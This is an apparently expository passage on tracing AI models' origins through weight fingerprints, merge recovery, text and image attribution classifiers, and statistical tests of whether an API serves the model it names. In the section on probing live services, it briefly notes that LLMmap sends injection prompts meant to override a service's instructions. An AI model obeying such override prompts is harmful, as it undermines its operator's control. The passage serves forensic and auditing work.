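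Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a part that processes each token separately. Spanner combines the weight matrices of each part into a few summaries that stay the same if someone reorders or rotates the internal units. It expresses each summary as a table relating every shared token to every other. The full table would have about 600 million entries, so Spanner uses a fixed random procedure to compress it to 16,384 numbers. In Ritch's checks, this compression changed the final distance by less than 0.001.

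Each part of each layer is now a single vector. Together, a model's vectors span a subspace, just as two arrows from one point span a plane, and Spanner measures the angle between two models' subspaces. If $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the matrices that project onto them, the distance is

$$D(A,B) = \arccos\frac{\langle P_A, P_B\rangle}{\lVert P_A\rVert\,\lVert P_B\rVert}$$

where $\langle P_A, P_B\rangle$ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A distance of 0 means the subspaces coincide, and the maximum is $\pi/2$, or about 1.571. Duplicating a layer leaves the distance at 0, because a repeated vector adds no new direction. Deleting four of 28 layers should give $\arccos\sqrt{24/28} = 0.3876$, and Ritch measured exactly that.

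| Comparison | Spanner distance |
|---|---|
| Copy with units reordered, rotated or rescaled | under 0.000005 |
| Model fine-tuned for 10 steps | 0.0046 |
| Model fine-tuned for 100 steps | 0.0176 |
| 8-bit quantized copy | 0.020 |
| Fine-tune and its parent, median of 59 pairs | 0.141 |
| 4-bit quantized copy | 0.258 |
| 3-bit quantized copy | 0.528 |
| Independent models from different labs, median of 2,625 pairs | 1.568 |

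The 10-step result matters most for close siblings. Those 10 steps of training moved the model about a thousand times as far as a harmless rearrangement did. When Ritch added random noise to a model's weights, the squared distance between the original and noisy models was about 0.08 times the KL divergence between their outputs. If the same ratio holds for fine-tuning, siblings that differ by 0.001 nats per token would be about 0.009 apart. An investigator who needs 10,800 tokens to tell them apart by their text could then do so easily by their weights.

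Spanner ignores biases, the order of the layers and the direction of descent. It can also miss real relationships. After continued pretraining, the median distance was 1.441, close to that of unrelated models. Ritch did not test it against attempts to hide a model's origin.

### When quantization moves a model further than fine-tuning

In the table, the 4-bit copy is nearly twice as far from its original as a typical fine-tune is from its parent. Each of the table's three quantization figures comes from a single copy, but other measurements also show that quantization can change a model more than fine-tuning does. In the last section, 8-bit quantization changed a model's log probabilities slightly more than the median fine-tune did. Chen, Shang and Liu found that 4-bit quantization cut Qwen2.5-7B's subspace alignment to 0.357, while the official instruction-tuned version scored 0.823.

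So a distance from a known model can't by itself show whether a file is a quantized copy or a new fine-tune. Suppose Alder-Service and Alder-Code are each 0.141 from Alder, and the retailer serves a 4-bit copy of Alder-Service. The file would be about 0.258 from Alder-Service, 0.294 from Alder and 0.326 from Alder-Code, by Ritch's approximation that the squares of small, unrelated changes add up. Alder-Service is still correctly the nearest model, but an investigator who treated any distance above 0.2 as a sign of a different model would wrongly rule it out.

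With lighter fine-tuning, even the ranking becomes less reliable. If each sibling had trained for only 100 steps, the 4-bit copy would be about 0.258 from its source and 0.259 from the other sibling. That difference is about as large as the error that Spanner's compression can introduce.

Rounding should interfere less with comparisons of direction. Suppose it moves the weights three times as far as fine-tuning did, in an unrelated direction. After the investigator subtracts the unrounded base, the cosine between the file's weight change and its true source's falls from 1 to about 0.32, still far above the 0.023 typical of siblings. In five families, Li and colleagues quantized only the child to 8 bits, and their test still found the parent in 794 of 800 decisions. They did not report results at 4 bits.

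A better solution is to quantize every candidate in the same way as the seized file and compare the results with that file. Many quantization programs use no randomness, so the right candidate, program and settings could reproduce the file exactly, and matching hashes would then identify the source model.

### modelDNA and its verdicts

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) turns several published fingerprints into a tool that runs on a laptop. For a seven-billion-weight model, the tool reads 100 to 300 megabytes in about two minutes instead of downloading all 15 gigabytes. It samples 32 blocks of 16,384 weights from each large matrix. The positions of the blocks depend only on the matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool reads the same positions in any two models of the same shape.

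The tool combines four signals: the attention curves, the small vectors of scaling factors and biases, the cosine between the sampled weights, and the strengths of the main directions in the weight matrices. The last signal follows *Ghost in the Transformer*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, and is included because it survives reordering and rotation. A statistical model converts the four signals into a probability that the suspect model descends from a given model. If a signal is missing, the tool substitutes the average for unrelated models so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for a match.

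There are eight possible verdicts:

- exact copy
- quantized copy
- fine-tune
- same lineage, for heavier retraining
- likely merge
- same family, unresolved
- no match
- insufficient evidence

A positive verdict requires a probability of at least 0.90, and a probability between 0.50 and 0.90 gives the result "same family, unresolved". If two candidates from one family both pass and their probabilities are within 0.03 of each other, the tool reports that the data can't separate them. Bin Adil and Aamir give the example of a fine-tune that matches both version 0.1 and version 0.3 of Mistral-7B. This tie rule is a sensible safeguard because a forced choice is most likely to be wrong between close relatives.

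The main test used 15 real models whose publishers had documented their parentage. Bin Adil and Aamir scored 13 of them against eight candidate parents, and the tool ranked the right parent first every time. True parents scored at least 0.94, and none of the 107 wrong pairings scored above 0.66. The paper describes the range from 0.50 to 0.90 as empty on this data, but the 0.66 score falls within it.

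Bin Adil and Aamir left wrong parents from the right family out of the 107 pairings, which is reasonable because such models really are related. The false positive rate therefore covers only pairings across families and doesn't show how often the tool would confuse two siblings. The sample is also small. Even if the 107 pairings were independent, finding no false positives among them would be compatible with a true rate of almost 3%.

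In the benchmark, the tool correctly identified Llama 2 as the parent of Nous-Hermes, but it labelled Nous-Hermes a quantized copy instead of a fine-tune because the cosine between their weights was 0.9998. That corresponds to a change of about 2% of the length of the weight vector. A 4-bit copy of Mistral-7B changed more, by about 6% (a cosine of 0.998 with the original). The tool can also make the opposite mistake and label a base model quantized to 4 bits or fewer as a fine-tune, and it prints a note about this.

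The tool's reference database holds 37 base models, so a scan of Alder-Code 2 would at best trace it to Alder unless someone had added Alder-Code. The tool found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers, because it doesn't yet try to align models of different depths. Someone can also defeat three of the four signals by deliberately reordering or rotating the weights. Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the probabilities on artificial examples and advise users to trust the rankings and verdicts more than the exact values. At most, they say that the weights are "statistically consistent with derivation from" a particular model.

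### Recovering the ingredients of a merge

The investigator can use the same sampled weights to work out which models went into a merge. Every weight in Alder-Merge is the average of the corresponding weights in Alder-Service and Alder-Code, including those at the sampled positions. The investigator can therefore look for the proportions $\alpha_i$ of the candidates that best reproduce the merged model's sampled weights.

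Fitting the raw weights doesn't work, because the candidates are almost parallel and very different proportions fit about equally well. Bin Adil and Aamir require the proportions to sum to one, which lets them subtract a base $x_0$ from both sides:

$$y - x_0 \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\,(x_i - x_0)$$

Here $y$ is the merged model's sample and the $x_i$ are the candidates' samples. The fit now uses the weight differences, which are usually close to perpendicular, so the proportions are well determined.

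Bin Adil and Aamir tested the method on merges whose makers had published the proportions. For Monarch-7B, a merge of three fine-tunes in proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, they recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. For NeuralPipe-7B, whose proportions vary from layer to layer, the values they recovered for the attention matrices had a correlation of 0.999 with the published ones.

The paper also tested AlphaMonarch-7B, which descends from Monarch-7B, against Monarch-7B and two decoys. The fit gave Monarch-7B a proportion of 1.000 and the decoys roughly zero. This is the paper's closest experiment to picking the right relative from a list of candidates. Without Monarch-7B on the list, the fit assigned 0.44 to one of its ancestors, so the proportions are meaningful only if the list contains the real ingredients.

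The best mixture of several candidates always fits at least as well as the best single candidate, so a good fit doesn't prove that a merge took place. The tool therefore calculates a gain, the share of the best single candidate's error that the mixture removes. The gain is near 1 for an exact merge and about 0.4 for a merge fine-tuned afterwards. A sibling that isn't a merge can reach about 0.25. The tool reports a merge only when the gain is 0.30 or above.

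Simple geometry can produce the same sibling's gain that Bin Adil and Aamir attribute to chance. Suppose a law firm makes Alder-Legal by fine-tuning Alder, without merging any models, and an investigator tests it against Alder-Service and Alder-Code only. If all three models' weight differences from Alder have length 1 and are perpendicular, Alder-Legal is at a squared distance of 2 from each candidate. It is at a squared distance of only 1.5 from their average, because averaging the two siblings moves the result towards Alder. The average therefore has 25% less squared error than either candidate alone.

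On the same assumptions, listing three siblings would remove 33%, which is above the threshold. Adding the base, Alder, to the list solves the problem. The squared distance from Alder to Alder-Legal is 1, and no mixture of the siblings is closer. An investigator should therefore always include the base among the candidates.

The threshold also causes misses. The tool labelled Monarch-7B ambiguous because its gain was only 0.219, even though the tool had recovered the model's recipe almost exactly. The weight differences of two of its parents had a correlation of 0.987, and the merging method had randomly discarded part of each parent's changes.

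### Why distillation leaves no trace of the teacher

Weight comparisons can't reveal distillation from an unrelated model. Distillation uses only the teacher's outputs, adjusting the student's weights until its answers resemble the teacher's. Many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs, so this training doesn't push individual weights towards the teacher's values.

In Ritch's measurements, the median distance between a distilled student and its teacher was 1.568, the same as for independent models, though only four such pairs had teachers with public weights. The median distance between a student and the base it started from was 0.478. If a rival fine-tunes its own base model on Alder-Code's answers, an investigator with the weights could identify the rival's base but would find no sign of Alder-Code. This conclusion is less certain if the student also starts from Alder, because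 imitating Alder-Code may then move the student's weights in a direction similar to that of Alder-Code's own fine-tuning.

Distillation can also hide the fact that one model's weights came from another's. Meta made Llama 3.2 1B by cutting down the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 and then training the result extensively on larger models' outputs. Spanner measures a distance of 1.565 between the two models, almost exactly what it measures between unrelated models. A distance near the maximum therefore doesn't prove that a developer started from scratch.

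## Experiments that attribute text and images to a model

An investigator who can't get the weight files has to work from the model's outputs. The usual method is to train a classifier on many outputs from each candidate model, then run it on the disputed text or image. This needs no token probabilities, so it works even on text copied from a screenshot. But a classifier that separates model families well may do little better than guessing when the candidates are siblings.

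### Early experiments, 2021 to 2023

Diwan, Chakravorty and Shafiq (2021), in *Fingerprinting Fine-tuned Language Models in the Wild*, ran what they believed was the first test of attributing text to fine-tuned models. The candidates were 108 sibling bots on r/SubSimulatorGPT2, a Reddit forum where bots post and reply to one another. The forum's moderators had made each bot by fine-tuning the small version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on 500,000 posts and comments from a different part of Reddit. The researchers trained classifiers on 800 comments from each bot and tested them on another 200, using at most the first 75 tokens of each comment.

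The best classifier identified the right bot for about 43% of the comments (its recall), whereas random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. When it named a bot, it was right about 46% of the time (its precision). The right bot was among its top ten guesses for about 70% of comments. Reducing the number of candidate bots from 108 to ten raised precision and recall only to 63% and 62%.

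The researchers also let the classifier abstain when its first and second choices had similar probabilities. Precision rose to about 87% and recall fell to 27%, so the classifier gave an answer for roughly three comments in ten. That could be enough for an investigator with hundreds of posts from one account, but someone with a single post would usually get no answer.

Much of the attribution depended on topic. The bot trained on r/wallstreetbets, a stock-trading forum, wrote about buying "puts", and its comments formed the most distinct cluster. The comments of the r/science and r/askscience bots lay close together. A set of 220 traditional measures of vocabulary and style reached a precision of only 17%, and a method based on word predictability reached 8%. Diwan and colleagues suspect that pre-training affects word probabilities more than fine-tuning does. But they measured predictability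 with general-purpose models rather than the candidate models, so this result is weak evidence about the likelihood-ratio comparison described earlier.

In an incident, the topic of a response is often poor evidence of which model wrote it, because the user chooses the topic. If a customer asks Alder-Code about a refund, its answer will be about refunds.

The next well-known test was a contest held in August and September 2022, in which contestants had to identify only the family each model belonged to. *Machine Learning Model Attribution Challenge* (Merkhofer, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2023) reports that they could send prompts to 12 anonymous fine-tuned models and had to match each one to a base model on a published list, or to "none". The best of the 13 teams got seven right. Three other teams got six, as did the organisers' automatic method, which used 500,000 queries.

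The three highest-ranked teams worked by hand. They asked the models about the current president or COVID-19 to estimate when a base model's training data ended, and they tried prompts in other languages. Some contestants noticed that two models were slow to load and matched them to the largest base models.

Two of the 12 models were siblings, both fine-tuned from GPT-2, but "GPT-2" was the correct answer for both. One contestant discovered that a model's fine-tuning data included Beatles lyrics, which could have distinguished that model from its siblings but did not help identify the base. One of the 12 had no base on the list, and only one team answered correctly for it.

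*Matching Pairs* (Foley, Rawat and colleagues, 2023) automated the same task with ten base models and one fine-tune of each. Its best classifier was trained on the base models' responses, then took a majority vote over a fine-tune's responses to many prompts. It traced eight of the ten fine-tunes to the right base. Choosing the base under which the responses were most predictable worked for only one fine-tune, because repetitive text is predictable under almost any model. Because each base had only one fine-tune, the experiment could not test whether the method can tell siblings apart.

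### From eight families to one adapter

In October 2026, Modarres and colleagues published a more systematic study of how accuracy falls as the candidates become more alike. They sent 799 open-ended prompts to 19 models from eight families and described each response with four groups of features:

- 25 behavioural counts, such as the numbers of paragraphs, headings and commas
- stylometric features, such as variety of vocabulary and common sequences of parts of speech
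- lexical features, which record how often the response uses particular words, word pairs and short strings of characters
- a semantic embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that another model computes to represent the response's meaning

A simple classifier (logistic regression) then learned to identify the source from one group or all four. The researchers kept all responses to a prompt in either the training or the test data, so the classifier never trained on other answers to a test prompt.

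With one model from each of the eight families, the combined features identified the source of 81% of single responses, against 12.5% by chance. The lexical features alone identified 80%, and the behavioural counts alone identified 52%. The classifier learned more from word choice than from layout, although readers can easily notice differences in layout.

| Candidates | Chance | Accuracy on one response |
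|---|---|---|
| One model from each of eight families | 12.5% | 81% |
| Teacher and distilled student, three pairs | 50% | 75% to 99.6% |
| Two versions of Mistral Small (24B) | 50% | 94% |
| Two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash | 50% | 67% |
| Llama models, six pairs | 50% | 61% to 72% |
| Qwen3-8B with and without an adapter | 50% | 68% to 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with and without an adapter | 50% | 58% to 60% |
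| Neighbouring strengths of one Qwen adapter | 50% | 55% to 57% |
| Neighbouring strengths of one Llama adapter | 50% | 51% to 53% |

The adapter rows are averages over several strengths, and their ranges cover the four feature groups used separately. The other rows use the combined features.

Most of the Llama pairs are not siblings in the sense used here. Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, which the classifier told apart 61% of the time, differ too much in size to have started from the same full set of weights. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, so they could share base weights, and the classifier told them apart 66% of the time. The two Mistral versions are also the same size but were far easier to tell apart, so a similar name and size are poor guides to how alike two models' writing will be.

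After distillation, a student's writing was still distinguishable from its teacher's. A student of Mistral NeMo was almost perfectly separable from its teacher, and the other two pairs were at least as easy to separate as any of the Llama pairs. So an investigator who suspects distillation can't expect a classifier trained on the teacher's answers to recognise the student.

Accuracy usually rose when the researchers first averaged the embeddings of all the candidates' responses to a prompt and subtracted that average from each one. For Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B it reached 73%, and for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini it rose from 79% with the combined features to 88%. The subtraction removes the prompt's contribution, but it requires the original prompt and a response to it from every candidate. It also makes the test easier, because with two candidates the classifier in effect has both responses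 and only has to decide which model wrote which.

### One adapter at different strengths

The adapter experiment is the study's most controlled comparison of close relatives. Modarres and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and trained two LoRA adapters for each, one on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and one on MATH (harder competition problems). Each adapter learned from 1,200 examples. They then scaled the learned weight change $\Delta W$ up or down without any more training:

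$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

At $\alpha=0$ the model is the unchanged base, and at $\alpha=1$ the adapter has its full effect. The researchers generated responses at $\alpha$ values of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They compared each version with the base and with the next weaker version.

Stronger adapters made the adapted model easier to tell from its base. Averaged over all strengths, accuracy was about 58% to 60% for Llama and 68% to 70% for Qwen. Accuracy at telling neighbouring strengths apart was 51% to 53% for Llama and 55% to 57% for Qwen. Each comparison used 1,598 responses, so chance could easily move a single result by two percentage points. Many neighbouring Llama versions were therefore indistinguishable in practice.

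Versions adapted at neighbouring strengths are harder to tell apart than most siblings, because their weights move from the base in the same direction and differ only in how far they move. On average, the squared distance in weights from an adapted version to the base was about 13 times the squared distance between neighbours. Siblings trained on unrelated data usually move in nearly perpendicular directions, so Alder-Service and Alder-Code should be easier to tell from each other than either is from Alder.

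The researchers did not test that prediction, because they never compared the GSM8K adapter with the MATH adapter. Those two may also be more alike than siblings trained on unrelated tasks, since both learned to solve maths problems. The test prompts were general requests, and maths questions might have separated the adapted models from their bases more clearly, as questions about politics separated the groups of adapters in Helm and colleagues' experiment.

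The low accuracies are also partly due to the classifiers. A perfect likelihood-ratio test would need only 0.13 nats of evidence in an entire response to reach 60% accuracy. If two models differed by 0.03 nats per token, like the neighbouring pretraining snapshots discussed earlier, a 300-token response would contain 9 nats of evidence on average. The text probably contains much more evidence than a classifier trained on several hundred examples can extract, so an examiner who can compute each candidate's token probabilities should do that first.

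### Paraphrases, short texts and constrained tasks

People often edit a model's answer before anyone investigates it. To imitate this, Modarres and colleagues had GPT-4o mini fully rewrite every response while keeping its meaning. Accuracy across the eight families fell from 81% to 72%. When they also removed the formatting, capitals and punctuation and cut up to 15 words from each end, accuracy fell to 56%. That is still more than four times chance, so paraphrasing doesn't reliably hide a model's family.

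The same treatment comes much closer to hiding which relative wrote the text. Accuracy on the six Llama pairs was between 55% and 60% afterward. For Llama 3.1 70B and 3.3 70B, it fell from 64% to 55%. (The 64% is lower than the 66% above because the paper gives two slightly different sets of figures for the unedited Llama responses.) By the voting formula given earlier, an investigator would need about 450 independent answers instead of about 65 for a 99% reliable verdict.

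Shorter texts also make the task harder. For the heavily edited responses with at least 400 words, accuracy across the eight families was about 50% with the full response, about 27% with the last 50 words, and about 22% with 50 words from the beginning or middle. The end was also the most informative part when the excerpts were longer, so a screenshot that cuts off the end of an answer may lose some of the best evidence.

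The kind of task had an even larger effect on accuracy. The researchers trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, which contained 40 prompts for each of five tasks. It identified the right family for 95% of responses that argued a case or gave advice, 88% of creative writing and 85% of explanations. Accuracy was only 36% for rewriting a supplied passage and 39% for combining supplied notes into an answer. These two tasks fix most of the content in advance, so the model has fewer choices to make.

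This matters because many deployed services work from supplied material. If Alder-Service answers from the retailer's returns policy, its replies are more like responses to the note-combining task than to the advice task. Accuracy also varied by model. On the note-combining task, the classifier recognised every response from Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 12.5% of those from Gemma, the same as chance. Average accuracy across all candidates can therefore be misleading about the model under investigation.

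The reference texts should be in the same language as the disputed text. The classifier was right about 86% of the time when trained and tested in Persian, and about 84% in Chinese. A classifier trained on English responses was right only 35% of the time on Persian and 39% on Chinese, though it didn't use the lexical features, which don't carry over between scripts.

Modarres and colleagues point out that some of the traces may also come from the software around a commercial model rather than its weights. If two companies serve the same copy of Alder-Service with different system prompts, a classifier trained on one company's answers may do worse on the other's. The adapter experiment avoids this problem because it changed only the weights and kept the prompts and generation settings the same.

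### Probing a live service

If the suspect service is still running, an investigator can choose questions that reveal differences between models. LLMmap, LLMPrint and AdaptPrint all do this, but they were designed for different purposes.

LLMmap, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, sends a fixed set of handwritten prompts and trains a neural network to recognise the responses. Some of the prompts are injection prompts, which try to override the service's instructions. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a rival method, tested whether LLMmap could recognise descendants of Llama 3 8B. LLMmap recognised 79% of those with further training and wrongly accepted 8% of the fine-tunes of other bases. With quantized models it did worse than guessing, recognising 33% of the true descendants and accepting 56% of the others. These figures measure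 how well LLMmap recognises a family, so they don't show how well it tells siblings apart.

LLMPrint, the rival method, looks for prompts on which the base model is almost undecided between two words. It begins with the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary" and adds a string of tokens. A search program then changes the string step by step to minimise

$$-\log\sigma(z^+ - z^-) \;+\; \alpha\,|z^+ - z^-| \;+\; \beta\,\max\Big(0,\ \log\sum_k e^{z_k} - z^+\Big)$$

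Here $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the base model's scores for the two chosen words, the sum runs over every other token, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights set by the researchers. The first term makes the model prefer the first word, the second keeps that preference slight, and the third keeps other words from outscoring the two chosen ones. A slight preference is unlikely to appear by chance in an unrelated model, and keeping the other words' scores lower helps the preference persist through retraining.

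Each prompt provides one bit, which records which of the two words the suspect model prefers. The investigator counts how many of about 300 bits match the base model's and compares that count with the usual count for unrelated models. One query per prompt is enough if the service gives token probabilities, but if it returns only text, the investigator has to repeat each prompt about 100 times, for some 30,000 queries in all.

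Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on five base models and about 700 fine-tuned or quantized versions of them. Using token probabilities, LLMPrint recognised 90% to 97% of each base's fine-tunes, with a false positive rate of at most 0.6%. Using text alone, it recognised 87% to 96%, with a false positive rate of at most 1.5%. The fine-tunes it missed had often lost much of their general ability. For example, the missed descendants of Mistral 7B had dropped by an average of about 20 percentage points on the benchmark where each declined most.

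This experiment tested family recognition, since the wrong candidates all descended from other bases and every sibling counted as a correct match. The individual bits might still help separate siblings, because each fine-tune could reverse a different set of slight preferences. An investigator with access to both siblings could also search for prompts on which the two prefer different words, but Hu and colleagues tested neither idea.

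*AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) starts from the suspect service's answers. Li, Zhang and Meng argue that fixed questions often fail on real services, since a medical assistant may refuse a programming question and a safety filter may block an injection prompt. They therefore have another language model write questions suited to the service's subject. These questions are specific enough that a model answers them in much the same way each time, but not so simple that every model gives the same answer.

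The method then makes three comparisons. It asks each candidate the same questions, has the candidates continue the service's response, and asks follow-up questions about that response. It picks the candidate whose answers are most similar overall. With 27 candidates and 18 different system prompts, the first choice was right 80.6% of the time, which was 32.5 percentage points better than the baseline method. The right model was among the top three 90.3% of the time.

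Using the service's own response helps because a hidden system prompt has already shaped it. In a preliminary experiment, Li and colleagues collected 50 responses from each of four models and measured how predictable each response was under each model. Under each model, its own responses were generally the most predictable. The four included Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, so the pattern held even between models from the same maker.

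The 80.6% figure measures recognition across the whole list of 27, not how often AdaptPrint confuses two fine-tunes of the same base. A method can do well on a varied list while making most of its mistakes between closely related models. An investigator choosing between Alder-Service and Alder-Code should first test the method on known responses from those two models.

### Image generators

LineagePrint, the method in Chen and colleagues' study of image generators, attributes a set of images from one source to a generator by analyzing them together. Software trained to detect generated images first turns each image into a list of numerical features. The method keeps only the combinations of features that best separate a group of known, or "registered", generators, and averages them over the set to reduce the influence of what the pictures show. It then subtracts the corresponding average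 for generated images that were compressed and resized in the same way, which gives the set's fingerprint. The method matches the set to the registered generator with the nearest fingerprint, or to none if even the nearest is too far away.

The researchers tested how well descendants match their base, using 18 related models, mostly from the Stable Diffusion family, and sets of 16 images. They classed eight models as light descendants, including four merges, a distilled model and a lightly fine-tuned one. LineagePrint assigned 551 of 576 sets from these models to the correct base, but only 1 of 360 sets from heavy style fine-tunes, which developers had trained towards a distinct look such as anime.

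Those totals come from eight and five models respectively, each with 72 overlapping sets, so they are weaker evidence about new models than the number of sets suggests. Of the 25 misses among the light descendants, 22 came from one merge that took three quarters of its weights from a heavy style fine-tune. Newer families gave mixed results. A distilled version of FLUX.1-dev matched its base in 96% of sets, but a portrait fine-tune did so in only 4%.

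Besides style, a different decoder can keep a heavy fine-tune from matching its base. The decoder is the component that turns the internal result of this kind of image generator into pixels. When the researchers replaced the decoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with that of version 2.1, all 24 sets matched version 2.1 instead. Openjourney, one of the five heavy style fine-tunes, came with a different decoder from its base. With the base's decoder, all 24 of its sets matched the base. Image size also affected matching. None of SDXL's sets matched SDXL when the model produced 512-pixel images, because the registered fingerprint came from its usual, larger images.

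### Separating fine-tunes of the same image model

A match with the base model doesn't identify which of its descendants produced the images. Chen and colleagues also ran a test closer to the sibling problem, using 495 community fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion models. They registered 32 fine-tunes from one family, with eight reference images each. They then tested whether LineagePrint could determine if a set of images came from one of those 32 or from one of 83 unregistered fine-tunes in the same family.

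When the unregistered fine-tunes came from the same family, the AUROC was between 0.61 and 0.69, depending on the family, the number of images and the version of the method. When they came from the other family, it was between 0.75 and 0.90. So if the images came from a fine-tune missing from the investigator's list, the method will often attribute them to a related model on the list. Simpler measures of distance between sets did about equally well within a family, which suggests that the small number of reference images or the choice of features may be the main limitation.

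Results for individual models ranged from near-perfect separation to none. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 are true siblings, both trained from version 1.2. With version 1.5 registered and 1.4 left out, LineagePrint separated 1.4's images from those of the registered generators with an AUROC of 0.63. Images from version 1.5 itself, made with different settings, also scored 0.63, so the method gave no sign that version 1.4 was a different model. DreamShaper-8, a heavy style fine-tune of version 1.5, scored 0.98.

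Both failures depend on how much fine-tuning changes the base model's fingerprint. A light fine-tune keeps the fingerprint, so the model is easy to place in its family but hard to tell from its siblings. Heavy fine-tuning makes the model easy to recognise as new, but LineagePrint may assign it to the wrong base.

An investigator could use features from the fake-image detector to find the model's family, and features from CLIP, a model that represents what a picture shows, to narrow down the fine-tune. In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained adapters on photographs and on anime for each of two base models. The base model explained 61% of the variation in the detector's features, and the style explained 24%. In CLIP's features, the base model explained 24% and the style 57%. But style partly depends on the request, as topic did in the Reddit experiment. If a user asks a model fine-tuned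 on photographs for an anime picture, CLIP's features could point to the wrong sibling.

A mismatch in image processing can also produce false alarms. LineagePrint sets its threshold for declaring a generator unknown using comparison images from registered generators. It wrongly flagged 35% of image sets from registered generators when the comparison images were unprocessed, but only 2% when they had gone through the same processing as the disputed images. The target was 5%. An investigator examining a picture from a social network therefore needs to upload the comparison images to the same network and download them again.

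### Models that differ only in their random seed

Siblings can be even more alike than the adapters in these experiments. Suppose the software firm fine-tunes Alder twice on the same code with the same settings, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and any other random choices. The topic and style of the training data could not then distinguish the two models.

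An investigator can't assume that two models' outputs are indistinguishable just because the models were trained on the same data. Modarres and colleagues cite *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Suzuki, Ri and Takase, as evidence that models can be distinguishable even when they differ only in details such as their starting weights or the order of their data. For images, Chen and colleagues cite 2019 work by Yu, Davis and Fritz, who learned fingerprints that separated generators differing only in their training seed.

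Attribution will probably be less successful with siblings. Models with different random starting weights can diverge throughout pretraining, whereas siblings start from the same weights and usually train for far less time. Models that differ only in data order are a closer comparison, but data order could have a much smaller effect over a short fine-tuning run than over a full pretraining run.

A direct test would fine-tune one base model several times with different seeds, collect each model's answers to the same prompts, and measure both how accurately a classifier tells the models apart and how much their token probabilities diverge. It should also include two batches of answers from a single model. If the classifier appears to separate those too, it is responding to something other than the model's identity.

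## Tests of whether a service runs the model it names

If the retailer advertises that its chatbot runs Alder-Service, an investigator can check the claim without training a classifier. The investigator sends the same prompts to the chatbot and to a trusted copy of Alder-Service, then uses a two-sample test to check whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

### What the answer "different" leaves open

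Let $P$ be the distribution of answers from the reference copy and $Q$ the distribution from the service. The null hypothesis is that $P = Q$ on the chosen prompts. The test measures the gap between the two samples and computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the null hypothesis is true. If the investigator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05, a service that runs the model it names will still fail about 5% of the time.

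A rejection means only that the service differs from the reference in some way. The chatbot could be running Alder-Code, a 4-bit copy of Alder-Service, or Alder-Service itself with a new system prompt. A pass isn't proof either, because a close sibling can pass if the investigator collects too little text.

To find out which sibling is running, the investigator could list the candidates, repeat the test with each one as the reference, and keep those that pass. If the service runs a listed sibling in the same way as the reference copy, that sibling passes 95% of the time, however long the list is. If every sibling fails, the service is probably running an unlisted model or using different settings.

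However, wrong siblings can pass the test too. Suppose it detects each wrong sibling 75% of the time, roughly what Model Equality Testing achieved on the hardest pairs of Llama models. With nine wrong siblings, an average of 2.25 would pass, and the investigator would rule out all nine only about 7.5% of the time if the results were independent. Larger samples would help. None of the studies below tried this procedure on a set of fine-tunes known to share a base.

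### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues measure the gap by counting matching tokens. In their main experiments, they took 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles as prompts and collected an average of ten continuations of each from both sources, up to 50 tokens long. For every pair of answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then computes

$$\text{gap} = \bar{k}_{PP} + \bar{k}_{QQ} - 2\,\bar{k}_{PQ}$$

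where $\bar{k}_{PP}$ is the average count for two reference answers, $\bar{k}_{QQ}$ for two service answers, and $\bar{k}_{PQ}$ for one of each. If two answers from the same source match at six positions on average and a mixed pair matches at four, the gap is $6 + 6 - 8 = 4$. If both sources are the same, the gap should be close to zero. To get a p-value, the investigator repeatedly draws two batches from the reference alone, or shuffles the answers between the two groups, and counts how often the gap is at least as large.

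The test had a median detection rate of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or code. After one pass through the data, the test detected each fine-tune more than half the time, even though all the prompts came from Wikipedia. An investigator may therefore be able to detect fine-tuning without knowing its purpose. But these experiments compared each fine-tuned model with its parent, not with a sibling.

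In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a particular model) for four Llama models. They compared each endpoint with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights and flagged only the 11 that failed both tests. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The Perplexity version's answers were less varied than the original's, which could be due to a different model or just different settings.

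### The rank-based uniformity test

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, propose a test that sends each prompt to the service only once. The investigator needs the reference model's weights to run it locally. The test has four steps:

1. Collect one answer from the service and 100 from the reference model for each of 100 prompts.
2. Score every answer by how surprising its tokens are to the reference model. The model's most probable next token has rank 1, the second most probable has rank 2, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
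3. Find the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random. If 30 score lower, the service's answer gets a value of 0.30.
4. Check whether the 100 values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be if the service runs the reference model.

For the last step, the researchers sort the $n$ values from lowest to highest, $u_1, \dots, u_n$, and compute the Cramér–von Mises statistic,

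$$\omega^2 = \sum_{i}\left(u_i - \frac{i-0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

which grows as the values move away from even spacing. Because the prompts can be ordinary user requests, a provider would have trouble recognising the test and sending those requests to the genuine model.

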